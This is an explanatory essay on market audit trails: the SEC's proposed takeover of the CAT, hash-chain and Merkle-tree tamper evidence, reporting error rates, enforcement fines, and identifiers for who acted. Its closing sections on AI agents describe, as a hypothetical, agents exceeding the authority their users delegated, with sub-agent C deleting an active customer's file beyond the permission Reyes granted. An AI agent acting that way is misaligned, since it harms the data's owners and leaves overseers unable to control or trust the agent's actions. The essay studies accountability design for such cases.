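On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. It would rescind Rule 613, which made the exchanges and FINRA build the database, and adopt a new Rule 17a-26. Brokers and self-regulatory bodies would then report to the SEC or to a contractor it chose. The SEC (2026) describes the information they would report as substantially the same as today's.

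Firms would probably notice little difference at first. According to a law firm's summary in National Law Review, the SEC expects to keep the existing formats and method of linking orders. The new rule would allow only authorised regulatory staff to use CAT data, and only for regulatory purposes. It would also require brokers and exchanges to keep their own records of what they report for at least three years, so a copy would remain outside the government.

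If the SEC took over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the 29 self-regulatory bodies would lose ownership of the database but keep access to it. FINRA would then oversee its members using records owned by the SEC, its own regulator. The SEC can already search the CAT, so owning it would add little to the agency's ability to catch a neglectful self-regulatory body. But the SEC would gain control over the budget, the design and the terms on which the self-regulatory bodies use the data.

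The SEC would pay with money from Congress. That money ultimately comes from fees that the SEC charges the self-regulatory bodies under Section 31 of the securities statute, and the SEC expects them to pass those fees on to brokers and customers. Brokers might therefore save less than they hope. But the SEC would have to defend the CAT's cost to Congress every year, which addresses SIFMA's complaint about incentives. A new risk is that Congress might provide less than the database needs. CAT LLC raised this risk in June and pointed out that Congress had recently abolished the SEC's reserve fund.

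CAT LLC also argued that abolishing the CAT would leave "no realistic fallback", since FINRA has retired OATS. It did not use this argument to oppose SEC control, and it was open to a transfer if the SEC settled the unpaid loans, respected the owners' property rights and gave every self-regulatory body equal access without a licence fee. It feared that the SEC might otherwise use such fees to cover a shortfall in funding from Congress.

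The lack of a fallback is a good reason to keep the CAT running during any change of owner, but a weaker reason to keep it forever, because the regulators created the dependence themselves when they closed the older trails. A regulator setting up a central repository for another industry might do well to keep the earlier system usable until the new one has secure funding.

SIFMA (2026) welcomed the November proposal. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and as of 29 November the SEC had not announced a date for a final rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). FTF News reported that when Atkins outlined the takeover in August, he said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027. Until the SEC adopts a final rule, Rule 613 and the current owners remain in place.

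### Keeping the records at the firm and a digest outside

Cryptography can limit a firm's power to change the records it holds. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short digest. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte digest. The same file always gives the same digest, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest.

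In a hash chain, each digest depends on the current record and on the digest before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the digest after record i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. A toy version of H multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the number of shares in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the starting value is 1 and a firm records trades of 600, 150 and 250 shares.

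| Record | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 600 shares | 7 × 1 + 600 = 607 | 607 |
| 150 shares | 7 × 607 + 150 = 4,399 | 399 |
| 250 shares | 7 × 399 + 250 = 3,043 | 043 |

That evening, the firm deposits the last digest, 043, with its regulator. A month later, it changes the second trade from 150 shares to 160. This changes the second digest to 409 and the third to 113. When the regulator asks for the records and repeats the calculation, it gets 113 instead of 043 and knows that the firm has changed something.

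The toy function is easy to cheat. If the firm also changes the third trade from 250 shares to 180, the final digest returns to 043 and the fraud goes unnoticed. SHA-256 is useful because nobody knows how to find such a compensating change with it.

A firm that held the only copy of the digests could change a record, recalculate every later digest and present a consistent chain. If an outsider already held the original final digest, the change would be detectable, because the recalculated chain would end in a different one. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing a digest of its customers' documents in the *New York Times* every week, so falsifying an old document undetected would have meant altering copies of the newspaper all over the world.

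To confirm a single record in a chain, such as the first trade of the day, the regulator has to work through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until only one digest remains. The firm deposits this last digest, called the root.

Suppose there are four records, A, B, C and D, with digests a, b, c and d. The firm combines a and b into p, combines c and d into q, and combines p and q into the root. To prove that C was among the records, it gives the regulator C and two digests, d and p. The regulator calculates c from C, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result matches the deposited root, the regulator knows that C has not changed since the deposit, without having to see A, B or D.

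Each doubling of the number of records adds only one digest to the proof, so proving one record among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. With the chain, checking the first of those records would mean processing the other 1,048,575.

The proof can leak a little information. If record D is short and in a predictable format, someone could recover it from its digest d by hashing every plausible trade until one matched. Firms can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

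A matching digest proves that a record hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that the record was true. If the dealers in the PXRE case had deposited a digest of their late, unmarked trade reports that evening, the reports would still match it today. A digest would have been more useful against the NASD supervisor who advised a trader to change a trade's reported time, provided the firm had deposited it before the change. The interval between deposits matters because a firm that deposits once a day has up to a day to rewrite a record before depositing its digest.

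A digest also doesn't prove that the record is complete. An order that nobody wrote down isn't in the tree. A firm can also withhold trades that are in the tree. If a customer made ten trades and a regulator asks for all of them, the firm can hand over nine, each with a valid proof, and nothing in those proofs shows that a tenth exists. To catch the omission, the regulator would have to check the whole day's file against the root, or require firms to number each customer's trades in sequence. If the firm claims to have lost the file, the regulator can't recover any trades from the digest.

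### Choosing between the three

| | Firm keeps the records | Central repository | Firm keeps records, outsider holds a digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of access | Days to months to trace a customer with blue sheets | About two days for raw CAT data, six for linked orders | Same as firm-held records |
| Completeness | Can include messages and sign-offs, but nothing from other firms | Orders across the whole market, but few communications | Same as firm-held records |
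| Cost | Each firm pays for its own archive | About $147 million a year, plus firms' reporting costs | Slightly more than the firm's archive |
| Privacy | Regulators get what they request | Regulators can search every customer's coded trades | Regulators get what they request |
| Breach risk | One firm's customers, with names | The whole market's orders, without names | One firm's customers, with names |
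| Firm's power to alter or withhold | Can withhold, and may be able to alter | Can report falsely, but can't secretly change or take back a report | Can withhold, but can't secretly alter after the deposit |

A central repository is most valuable for events that involve several firms, because regulators can check the firms' reports against each other. Sending it a record that only one firm has, such as a manager's sign-off, would add cost and privacy risk without giving regulators a second account to compare.

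However, a firm under investigation has a motive to create missing sign-offs after the regulator asks for them. A daily digest would expose this. If all 3,300 or so brokers deposited a 32-byte root every evening, the regulator would receive about 106 kilobytes a day. If a sign-off dated 3 March didn't match the root deposited that day, that would be strong evidence that someone had written or changed it later. The regulator would still have to find out whether the manager read anything before signing. The same method would work for an AI agent's action log, which can also stay with the firm that runs the agent.

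## How accurate are the records that firms report about themselves?

A digest held by an outsider can prove that a firm hasn't changed a record, but the record may have been wrong from the start. Suppose a broker takes an order for 1,000 shares on Monday morning and must report it by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. If the broker reports it on Wednesday, the record is late. If it reports 100 shares, the record is wrong. If the broker records the order in its own system but leaves it out of the file it sends, the record is missing from the central database. If a trader takes the order on a personal phone and writes nothing down, there is no record of it anywhere.

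Late reports are the easiest fault to detect, because the database records when each report arrives. A wrong record looks correct until something contradicts it. A record missing from the database can be recovered from the firm's files if somebody notices the gap. If the firm never created a record, an investigator must rely on the other person in the conversation having kept one.

### How the CAT checks incoming reports

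FINRA CAT, which runs the database, first tests whether it can read a firm's file, and then whether each record in it is valid. A record with letters where the price should be fails, and the firm must repair it. This stage can't detect that a firm reported an order for 1,000 shares as 100, because 100 is a valid number.

The system then links the records of each order, within a firm and between firms, and flags records without a match. It also compares the records of off-exchange trades with the separate reports that firms file to publish those trades. FINRA CAT tells the firm about any errors, and a correction that arrives after 8 a.m. on the third day after the trade counts as late.

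Each month every firm gets a report card. The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Transaction Compliance Report Card Glossary* defines its main figure roughly as follows:

error rate = (late records + records with unrepaired errors) / records processed

A record with several faults counts as one error. Suppose a firm sends a million records, of which 3,000 are late and 1,500 remain unlinked. If 500 of these are both late and unlinked, the firm has 4,000 errors, a rate of 0.4%. The card compares this rate with those of firms that report similar volumes and of the whole industry, and gives the number of days on which the firm exceeded the maximum rate of 5%.

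Under FINRA's *6893. Timely, Accurate and Complete Data* (2017), a firm whose error rate exceeds the maximum is breaking the rules. The rule also sets each firm a separate threshold, based on how its error rate compares with the overall rate. Missing this threshold can lead FINRA to investigate but is not in itself a violation.

### What the published error rates measure

In June 2026 the error rate was 0.1789% for stocks and 0.2010% for options, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026). That is about two records in every thousand, and the maximum allowed is fifty. But firms sent 88.5 billion stock records for 12 March 2026, and at June's error rate about 158 million of them would be faulty.

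Late records made up about 92% of all errors over the 19 trading days from 13 February to 12 March, according to daily counts in the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). Two of those days, 17 and 18 February, account for about 70% of the total. Firms sent 2.15% of their options records late for 17 February, but only 0.0024% for 11 March. This pattern fits a missed deadline at a few large firms, or at a company that reports for several of them, better than carelessness across the industry.

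Firms can often repair a failed link within days. The percentages below are shares of the records that should have had a match, measured at the first check and again on the fifth day after the trade.

| Trade date | Records without a match | First check | Fifth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Stock orders sent to exchanges | 0.3072% | 0.0005% |
| 20 February | Options orders received from other firms | 1.1432% | 1.1141% |
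| 2 March | Options orders sent to other firms | 1.6482% | 0.1252% |
| 2 March | Options orders received from other firms | 1.7564% | 0.0174% |

Error feedback worked well on 2 March, and firms repaired about 99% of the unmatched records of options orders they had received. But they repaired under 3% of such records for 20 February.

Late reports have become a bigger problem for investigators. Brady (2025) explains in *Declawing The CAT* that FINRA CAT used to rebuild complete order histories when late records arrived. The SEC ended this practice in 2025 and left a quarterly process for adding late records, although regulators can still request a full rebuild for particular dates. In March 2026, the SEC eased the requirements for late records again, along with other cost cuts (SEC, 2026). A cancellation that arrives two weeks late may therefore be in the database but missing from the linked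 order history when a program searches for layering.

The published rates are also a poor measure of wrong data. If a false value is in the right format and the record still links, the CAT counts the record as correct. According to FINRA's guidance on CAT reporting, its examiners have found firms that failed to correct inaccurate data that had drawn no error feedback. The true share of faulty records is therefore probably higher than 0.2%, but nobody can tell from the error rate how much higher.

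Files that FINRA CAT can't read don't enter the calculation either. If a firm's only file of the day is unreadable, the firm has no processed records, and so no counted errors, until it sends FINRA CAT one it can read.

An error rate based only on new submissions can also miss old errors. Until the report card for October 2025, the error rate for customer and account data covered only what firms submitted each day (CAT NMS Plan, *CAIS Report Card Webinar Part 1*, 2025). A firm that submitted 100 faulty account records in January, never repaired them, and submitted only good ones in February would have had a February error rate of zero.

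### Why the other side's report catches more than the firm's own review

FINRA expects firms to compare samples of their CAT reports with their own order and trade records. This comparison catches translation errors, such as a program dropping a digit between the firm's system and the CAT file, but not orders missing from both. It may also miss a mistake that the firm's system made before the reporting program ran, because the report then matches the internal record.

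Another firm's report comes from a different system, and usually from people with no reason to repeat the mistake. Suppose broker A routes 100 orders to broker B, and B's software silently drops ten of them from its CAT file. B's reviewers sample the file and find no errors, because every record in it is correct. But A reported 100 routes, so ten of them have no match in B's file.

The ten unlinked records count towards A's error rate, even though A did nothing wrong. B's report card lists them as "named" errors, meaning other firms' unlinked records that mention B, and these don't count towards B's rate. They are excluded because an unlinked route doesn't prove which firm made the mistake. A might have sent the orders under the wrong identifier. The arrangement also gives A a reason to call B and resolve the problem. But a regulator who looked only at error rates would think B was the more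 reliable firm.

FINRA CAT began matching records between firms on 26 October 2020, four months after the largest firms started reporting. A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here* described the error rate that day as high, based on figures from a software vendor. Some of those errors must have existed all summer but could not be detected until matching began.

If each of two firms independently fails to report 1% of the orders that pass between them, both will miss the same order only 0.01% of the time. Matching the two firms' records can also give a rough estimate of how many orders both missed, by the same method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose firm A reports 950 orders, firm B reports 960, and 912 appear in both sets. B therefore reported 96% of the orders A reported (912 out of 950). If B was equally thorough about the orders A missed, its 960 records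 are 96% of the true total, which is 1,000. Between them the firms reported 998 different orders, so about two are missing from both sets.

The estimate fails when the two firms' omissions are related. The firms might use the same reporting vendor, with the same faulty program. They might both leave telephone orders out of their reports, or agree to falsify them, as the Nasdaq dealers did in the 1990s.

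Matching also covers only some of the data. The identifiers that link a route to its receipt do not include the number of shares, so a route of 100 shares can link to a receipt of 1,000, and someone has to compare the quantities separately. Only the broker reports which customer placed an order and when the broker first heard about it, so the regulator depends on the broker's account for those facts.

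### Instinet

The first significant CAT case was FINRA's settlement with the broker Instinet in August 2023, which a law firm describes on Mondaq. As a large firm, Instinet had to start reporting on 22 June 2020. It hired an outside company to convert its data and send it to the CAT, but didn't give that company adequate technical specifications. Some people at Instinet did not properly understand the specifications, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Instinet $3.8M for reporting deficiencies*. In early June, Instinet warned FINRA that it expected problems.

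Between 22 June and 6 November 2020, Instinet failed to report over 5.2 billion order events on time, about 17% of those it was required to report. It sent 2.7 billion of them by October 2020 and the other 2.5 billion by March 2021. From November 2020 to December 2022, FINRA found problems with at least 26 billion more events, about 8% of the total for those months. Instinet identified about 180 types of error, including wrong share quantities and wrong time stamps.

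FINRA also charged Instinet with failing to supervise its reporting. The firm first reviewed the accuracy of its data in the third quarter of 2021, more than a year after it began reporting, and then checked only once a quarter. If 26 billion events were 8% of the total, Instinet was reporting about 37 billion events a quarter, so a faulty program could produce billions of bad records between reviews. FINRA said Instinet had also responded poorly to warning signs. The firm paid $3.8 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant to examine its compliance.

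Instinet hired a reporting agent, but FINRA holds members responsible for what their agents send. Although Instinet warned FINRA about the problem before it started, there were still errors two and a half years later.

### What a fine per record says about deterrence

Instinet's $3.8 million fine covered about 31.2 billion events, or roughly a hundredth of a cent each. The per-event figure depends mostly on what one counts, as some other cases show, so a low figure does not by itself show that a fine is too small to deter violations.

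In October 2024 FINRA fined the trading firm Citadel Securities $1 million for inaccurately reporting about 42 billion events to the CAT. In January 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's market regulator, fined the broker Infinox Capital £99,200 for failing to report 46,053 transactions. In 2016 Citigroup's brokerage arm paid the SEC $7 million after a software error led it to omit 26,810 trades from its answers to more than 2,300 blue-sheet requests between 1999 and 2014. It took nine months to tell the SEC about the error after discovering it.

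Instinet also paid FINRA $165,000 for 54 inaccurate monthly reports on how it executed orders, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Instinet for alleged reporting rule violations*. The reports left out orders that some of Instinet's business units sent to one of its trading systems.

| Case | Main fault | Records affected | Fine | Fine per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities, CAT | Wrong | About 42 billion events | $1 million | 0.002 cents |
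| Instinet, CAT | Late or wrong | About 31.2 billion events | $3.8 million | 0.012 cents |
| Infinox, UK reports | Missing | 46,053 transactions | £99,200 | £2.15 |
| Citigroup, blue sheets | Missing | 26,810 trades | $7 million | $261 |
| Instinet, monthly reports | Wrong | 54 reports | $165,000 | $3,056 |

Instinet paid about 25 million times as much per monthly report as per CAT event, but that ratio doesn't reflect how seriously FINRA took each kind of record. One bad line of code can spoil a billion records as easily as a thousand, so a fine proportional to the number of records would mostly punish firms for being large. At Citigroup's rate, Instinet would have owed over $8 trillion.

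It makes more sense to compare the fine with what the firm saved by neglecting its records. If a firm saves S by doing the job badly, and there is a probability p that the regulator finds out and imposes a fine F, then the fine should deter a firm that cares only about money when

p × F > S

Whether a fine makes neglect more expensive than compliance depends on the chance of detection. Suppose good specifications and regular accuracy reviews would have cost Instinet $3 million, a figure invented for illustration. If detection were certain, a $3.8 million fine would make neglect more expensive, even before the cost of the consultant and the repairs. If the chance were one in two, the expected fine would be only $1.9 million, and neglect would be cheaper.

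The CAT database detects late reports automatically, so p, the probability of detection, is close to one, and modest fines may be enough if FINRA reliably imposes them. Wrong data that draws no feedback is much harder to find. Citigroup's error lasted 15 years, and a blue-sheet answer gives no sign of the trades it leaves out, because no second firm reports on the same request. This is a reason to impose the larger fine. It is also a reason to match records between firms, since a regulator can raise p by improving its checks without raising the fine, F.

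### Records that nobody made

Business that people discuss on personal phones is the least likely to be detected. When two traders use WhatsApp instead of the firm's messaging system, the firm has no copy, no error message appears, and the firm can truthfully tell a regulator it has handed over everything it kept. Investigators mostly learn of such messages from somebody else's phone or from an employee who admits to them.

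US regulators responded with much larger penalties. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $125 million in 2021, in the first of a series of cases. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. The average was around $20 million per firm, about five times Instinet's fine. In January 2025 twelve more firms agreed to pay a combined $63 million.

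No one can calculate a fine per message here, because no one knows how many messages there were. The size of the penalties makes sense under the formula above. If a firm has only a 2% chance of being caught, the fine has to be fifty times what the firm gains from the missing records. That gain may be large if a lost message would have proved fraud.

A firm can't read every employee's personal phone, and most of the unrecorded messages were probably routine. A penalty that falls on nearly every large firm starts to resemble a tax, which firms pay without changing their behavior much. The SEC has instead used leniency to make detection more likely. In September 2024 it charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no penalty, because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. Such leniency gives firms a reason to look for missing records, while the threat of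 a heavy fine alone might discourage them from looking.

### Replacing the thresholds with written procedures

The SEC's November 2026 proposal to take over the CAT would also change the rules on errors. According to the law firm's summary in National Law Review, it would drop both the industry-wide maximum and the firm-specific thresholds. Firms would instead have to correct misreported data, keep written procedures for correcting errors, and review those procedures at least once a year.

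The 5% maximum error rate is a weak standard of accuracy, so little is lost without it. It is about 25 times the industry's actual error rate. A firm that reported as many events as Instinet did between November 2020 and December 2022, some 325 billion, could have made 16 billion errors without exceeding it. The maximum also covers only the errors that the CAT's checks detect. A duty to correct wrong data applies whether or not the CAT has flagged the record, and written procedures could require firms to compare their reports with internal records, which might reveal errors the checks miss.

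It is easier to write a good procedure than to follow one. An examiner can confirm in an afternoon that a firm has a written procedure for monthly accuracy checks and that someone reviewed it in March, but finding out whether anyone did the checks properly takes much longer. A numerical threshold is a cruder test but harder to dispute, and FINRA can also use the firm-specific thresholds to decide where to look first.

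The SEC could get most of the benefit of both by ending the 5% rule but continuing to publish error rates and send firms their report cards. FINRA could then ask a firm with an unusually high rate to show what it had done about the errors under its written procedures. It could also start counting named errors, at least for firms that have many and repair few, so that a firm that fails to report an order would take some of the blame that now falls on the firm that reported it.

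## How does a record tie an action to an accountable person?

When a speed camera photographs a delivery van, the number plate identifies the van and the company's shift sheet shows who was driving. But if a manager set a schedule that nobody could meet without speeding, the manager should answer for it too.

An identifier in an audit trail can show which account or system acted, who operated it, or who is accountable for what it did. Most identifiers show only one of these. It is a mistake to treat an account number as a person, or a person's name as proof that they were in control.

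### Accounts and customers in the CAT

Each broker gives every trading account a Firm Designated ID, or FDID, which goes on the record of each new order. The FDID has to stay the same over time, but it identifies the account only within that broker, so a customer with accounts at two brokers has two unrelated FDIDs.

The coded customer identifier, called the CAT Customer ID or CCID, connects them. As the SEC describes it, two steps produce the code, so the CAT never receives a Social Security number. The broker first transforms the number into an intermediate value, and the CAT then transforms that value again:

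CCID = g(f(Social Security number))

Every broker has to use the same f, so a customer gets the same CCID wherever she trades. Brokers never see the result of g, so they don't know their customers' CCIDs. There are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, so someone who had f and a list of the intermediate values could apply f to every number and see which ones produced the values on the list. The intermediate values therefore need almost as much protection as the nine-digit numbers.

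The method is less reliable for foreign customers. If a foreign customer opens one account with a passport and another with a driving licence, the CAT may assign two CCIDs, and the customer's trades will look like those of two people.

Since the SEC removed names and addresses from the CAT for privacy reasons, regulators have had to trace a customer's code (CCID) to a person in stages. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (January 2026) describes the steps. Suppose the customer with CCID 88 sold shares through two brokers the day before a company announced bad news. The investigator looks up the FDIDs linked to 88, finds account X17 at one broker and Y302 at the other, and asks either broker whose account it is. Blue sheets don't include FDIDs, so this takes a separate manual request. An investigator who already has a suspect's Social Security number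 can use it to look up the CCID.

A second SEC order with the same title, *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued on 27 March, shortened the list of customer data again. Brokers will still report the type of customer and account, the clearing broker, the branch office, the registered representative (the broker's employee assigned to the account) and each individual's role in the account. They will also report when the account opened and closed, and when each person's role began and ended. CAT LLC estimated that the change would take nine to twelve months to implement. Moving the CAT to the SEC, as proposed, would leave these duties largely unchanged.

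The dates in the CAT data show who was authorised to trade in an account when an order was placed. Suppose a retired teacher opened an account in 2019 and let her son trade in it from March 2025 to June 2026. An investigator looking into a suspicious order from August 2026 could use the data to rule out the son as an authorised trader. If the order were from May 2025, the data would show that both had authority over the account but not which of them placed the order, because CAT links customers to orders through the account. To find out, the investigator would need the broker's login records or a recording of the call.

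The same limit applies inside the firm. An investigator can use the branch office and registered representative listed in the record to work out whom to call, but the representative assigned to the account may have had nothing to do with the order.

### Identifiers for whoever controls the trading

A large trader ID identifies the person who makes the trading decisions. Under the SEC's Rule 13h-1, anyone whose trading reaches two million shares or $20 million in a day, or twenty million shares or $200 million in a month, must register with the SEC, which issues a number that the trader must give to every broker it uses. The totals include every account over which the person has investment discretion, directly or through others they control. If a manager buys 500,000 shares for each of five funds in one day, no single fund reaches the threshold, but the manager has bought 2.5 million shares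 and must register.

The March order stopped the reporting of these numbers to the CAT. The SEC reasoned that regulators could still follow every customer by CCID. They can follow each fund this way, but five funds run by the same manager have five CCIDs, and an investigator now has to discover that they share a manager. The rule remains in force, and the SEC can still request the numbers from brokers through blue sheets. In April the SEC asked whether to raise the thresholds, for example to five times their present level, so that fewer traders would have to register.

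CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges and polices trading on them, requires each order to identify who entered it, which neither a CCID nor a large trader ID does. Its Rule 576 requires each person who enters orders to have a unique operator ID and forbids anyone to trade under somebody else's. An automated trading system uses the ID of the person or team that operates it. A separate flag shows whether a person entered the order by hand or software generated it.

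Suppose an automated system floods the market with orders at 2 p.m. The flag shows that software generated them, and the operator ID identifies a team of three. The exchange still needs the firm's shift roster to learn which of the three was watching the system. A team ID is a sensible compromise, since several people may be running the software together, but the exchange can trace the orders to one person only if the roster is accurate.

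Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/590, an investment firm's transaction report has one field for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and another for the one responsible for execution. The firm fills in the decision field only when it traded for itself or managed a client's money at its own discretion, because otherwise the client made the decision. The firm reports a person under a national identifier, such as a passport or tax number, and an algorithm under an identifier that the firm assigns. The algorithm's identifier must be unique to its set of code or trading strategy, and the firm may not reuse it for another.

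For a pension fund's purchase of shares, for example, the report might name the portfolio manager who chose the shares and give the code of the algorithm that split the order into small pieces. If the firm overpaid because the algorithm traded too fast, the regulator knows to start with the algorithm rather than the manager. When several people made the decision, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. Setting the criteria in advance stops the firm from picking a scapegoat after a trade goes wrong, although it could still write criteria under which the person named is always junior.

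When an algorithm both chose the shares and executed the order, the report can contain two algorithm codes and identify no person. The regulator then has to ask the firm who built the algorithm and who was in charge of it. A companion regulation on algorithmic trading helps by requiring firms to record who changed their trading software, who approved the change and when. Since 2017, FINRA has required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an equity trading algorithm, and those who supervise that work day to day, to register as securities traders. Their names don't appear on individual orders, but FINRA can discipline them.

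### How AI agents blur the three answers

Companies usually identify software by the credential it uses to log in. This may be a service account (a login created for a program) or an API key (a long password that one program presents to another). *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a figure that machine identities of this kind outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. If a company gives five agents the same key, the customer database records the same login for all five, and for any employee who has copied the key.

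An agent can instead work under its user's own login. This is convenient because the agent can open whatever the user can, and nobody has to set up new permissions. But if the agent deletes a file, the log shows that the user deleted it. The investigator then has a name, unlike with a shared key, but it may be the wrong one. CME's flag addresses the same ambiguity in trading, where the operator ID alone doesn't show whether a trader typed an order or her software sent it.

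Attribution is even harder when agents start other agents. An agent with a large task may create sub-agents, give each a part of the work and pass on its own credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe every such handover as a potential gap in accountability, because companies rarely check these relationships cryptographically or decide who answers for them. A handover can also give a sub-agent more access than it needs. For example, a sub-agent that only needs to read one folder may receive its parent's key to the whole database.

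In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, lists among the risks that agents may exceed the authority their user gave or meant to give them, and that their many-step reasoning may be hard to trace. His article creates no new requirements and does not propose an identifier for agents. FINRA's existing rules still apply, so a member firm would be responsible for its agent, much as Instinet was responsible for the company it hired to report its trades. Knowing that the firm is responsible doesn't help anyone find the responsible person inside it.

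### Proposals for identifying agents

The simplest proposal is to give agents identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests attaching one to each running instance of an AI system, so that two customers using the same model would have separately identifiable instances. The identifier could also carry information such as the system's history of incidents. An online shop that received a strange order from an agent could then refuse further orders from that instance without blocking everyone who used the same model.

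It is unclear when an agent has changed enough to need a new identifier. For example, a company might replace the model behind its refund agent but keep the name "refund-agent". One option is to follow the EU's rule for trading algorithms, which requires an identifier for each set of code or strategy, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and permissions. Zhao (2026) proposes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor check whether the logged versions of the model, tool descriptions and controls, such as approval steps, match those that were supposed to be in force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft on documentation that covers only models and datasets, leaving whole systems to later work.

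An agent's identifier doesn't show who gave the agent its authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed adding that information by building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards used to let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their design uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and specifies what the agent may do. A service that receives a request from the agent can check all three tokens before acting, and can record which user the agent is acting for.

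The same idea extends to sub-agents. If the first agent passes part of its authority to a second, the new token can record a delegation chain that names the second agent, the first, and so on back to the person who started the task. An OAuth standard from 2020 already lets a token list earlier actors, but only for information. A service deciding whether to allow a request considers only the person the token is about and the current actor. The chain is therefore more useful for investigating an action afterwards than for preventing it.

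Standards bodies took up agent identity in 2026. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working draft called AIMS that applies OAuth to agents. According to Zhao, the draft separates permissions a signed-in person approved from those an agent obtained on its own behalf. The draft creates no legal duty and may still change.

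Zhao uses an invented example to show why the origin of a permission matters. An agent sends two emails with attachments outside a firm. For the first, the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, recorded three seconds before the email was sent that a user named Alvarez had approved sending that file to that recipient. For the second, the agent's own log shows that Alvarez clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. Both entries name Alvarez, but only the first is backed by a system the agent doesn't control. Neither entry shows whether Alvarez read the attachment, which is a question of supervision rather than identity.

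SPIFFE, a standard that companies already use, gives each running program a cryptographic identity, which can establish which system acted but not which person is accountable for it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, has each agent publish a card listing its capabilities and how to authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that delegations made through this protocol still lack a verifiable record of who is accountable. They also describe ARIA, a model that records every handover between agents as a separate, verifiable link. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of agents to future work.

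### One deleted file in two logs

Suppose a sales manager named Reyes asks an agent, A, to clear out old customer files. A starts one sub-agent, B, to find customers who have bought nothing since 2020, and another, C, to delete their files. That afternoon an employee finds that the file of customer 4471, who placed an order last week, is missing.

If all three agents used one service account, the database log might look like this:

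| Time | Login | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:15 | crm-service | Reads file 4471 |
| 14:03:40 | crm-service | Deletes file 4471 |

The investigator can conclude that something with access to the crm-service login deleted the file at 14:03:40. It could have been any of the three agents, a nightly clean-up program running at the wrong time, or an employee who knew the password. Reyes doesn't appear in the log, so the investigator can't use it to disprove her if she denies asking for the deletion, or to clear her if she is falsely accused.

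With a delegation chain, each action carries the identity of the agent and the permission it acted under:

| Time | Who acted | Under | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Reyes | Own login | Gives A permission P1: read all customer files and delete those inactive since 2020, until 15:00 |
| 14:01:05 | Agent A | P1 | Starts B with permission P2: read only |
| 14:01:06 | Agent A | P1 | Starts C with permission P3: delete files inactive since 2020 |
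| 14:02:15 | Agent B | P2 | Reads file 4471 |
| 14:03:40 | Agent C | P3 | Deletes file 4471 |

The investigator now knows that C deleted the file, that C got its permission from A, and that A got its from Reyes. Reyes had authorised deleting only inactive customers' files, and customer 4471 was active, so the deletion went beyond what she had allowed.

This also shows that a control failed. The database accepted C's claim that the customer was inactive, either because it couldn't check or because nobody had set it up to. The investigator should next question whoever was responsible for the database's permissions. If P3 had allowed C to delete any file, A would have passed on more authority than it had, and the investigator would question whoever configured the system that allowed this. If P1 had covered all files, the trail would lead back to Reyes's decision.

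An investigator can still misidentify the cause from the delegation chain, which runs from Reyes to A to C and leaves out B. B may have made the original mistake by missing last week's order when it read file 4471 and putting the customer on the inactive list. C would then have deleted exactly what it was told to delete. The chain records only how authority was delegated, so to find the mistake, the investigator also needs the messages in which B gave the information to A and A gave it to C.

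### Naming someone who could not have intervened

An investigation that stops at the person named in a log may miss others who were responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator with little real control over a highly automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company that built it.

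Reyes is a good candidate. She gave a limited permission at 14:00 and went to a meeting. The deletion came three minutes and forty seconds later, with no alert or request for approval. She could have withdrawn the permission, but she had no reason to. A company that named Reyes as the accountable person in its incident report would have met a rule requiring a name, but learned nothing about the faulty permissions. If managers come to expect this, they may refuse to be named, or insist on approving every trivial step to protect themselves.

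Leaving the name out of the record would be worse. When a dozen people each configured part of a system, each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the harm. Requiring a named person to answer for the system gives at least one person a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent starts work. It also gives the regulator someone to contact, who need not be the person it punishes.

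The better reply to Elish's objection is that an identifier should lead to whoever had both the authority and the means to change what happened. In this case, more than one person did. Reyes had the authority to choose what the agent could delete, and she used it reasonably. The database administrator could have made the system check each customer's last order, or keep deleted files for thirty days. If the company bought the agent from a developer that had made it impossible to limit what sub-agents could do, that developer is also partly responsible.

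A regulator can check much of this by asking the firm to show that the named person's login had permission to pause the agent that afternoon, and that the person received some notice while there was still time to act. If the firm can't show both, it hasn't shown that the named person could have paused the agent. Similarly, the CAT records start and end dates for each person's role in an account, which lets an investigator exclude people who had no authority on the day.

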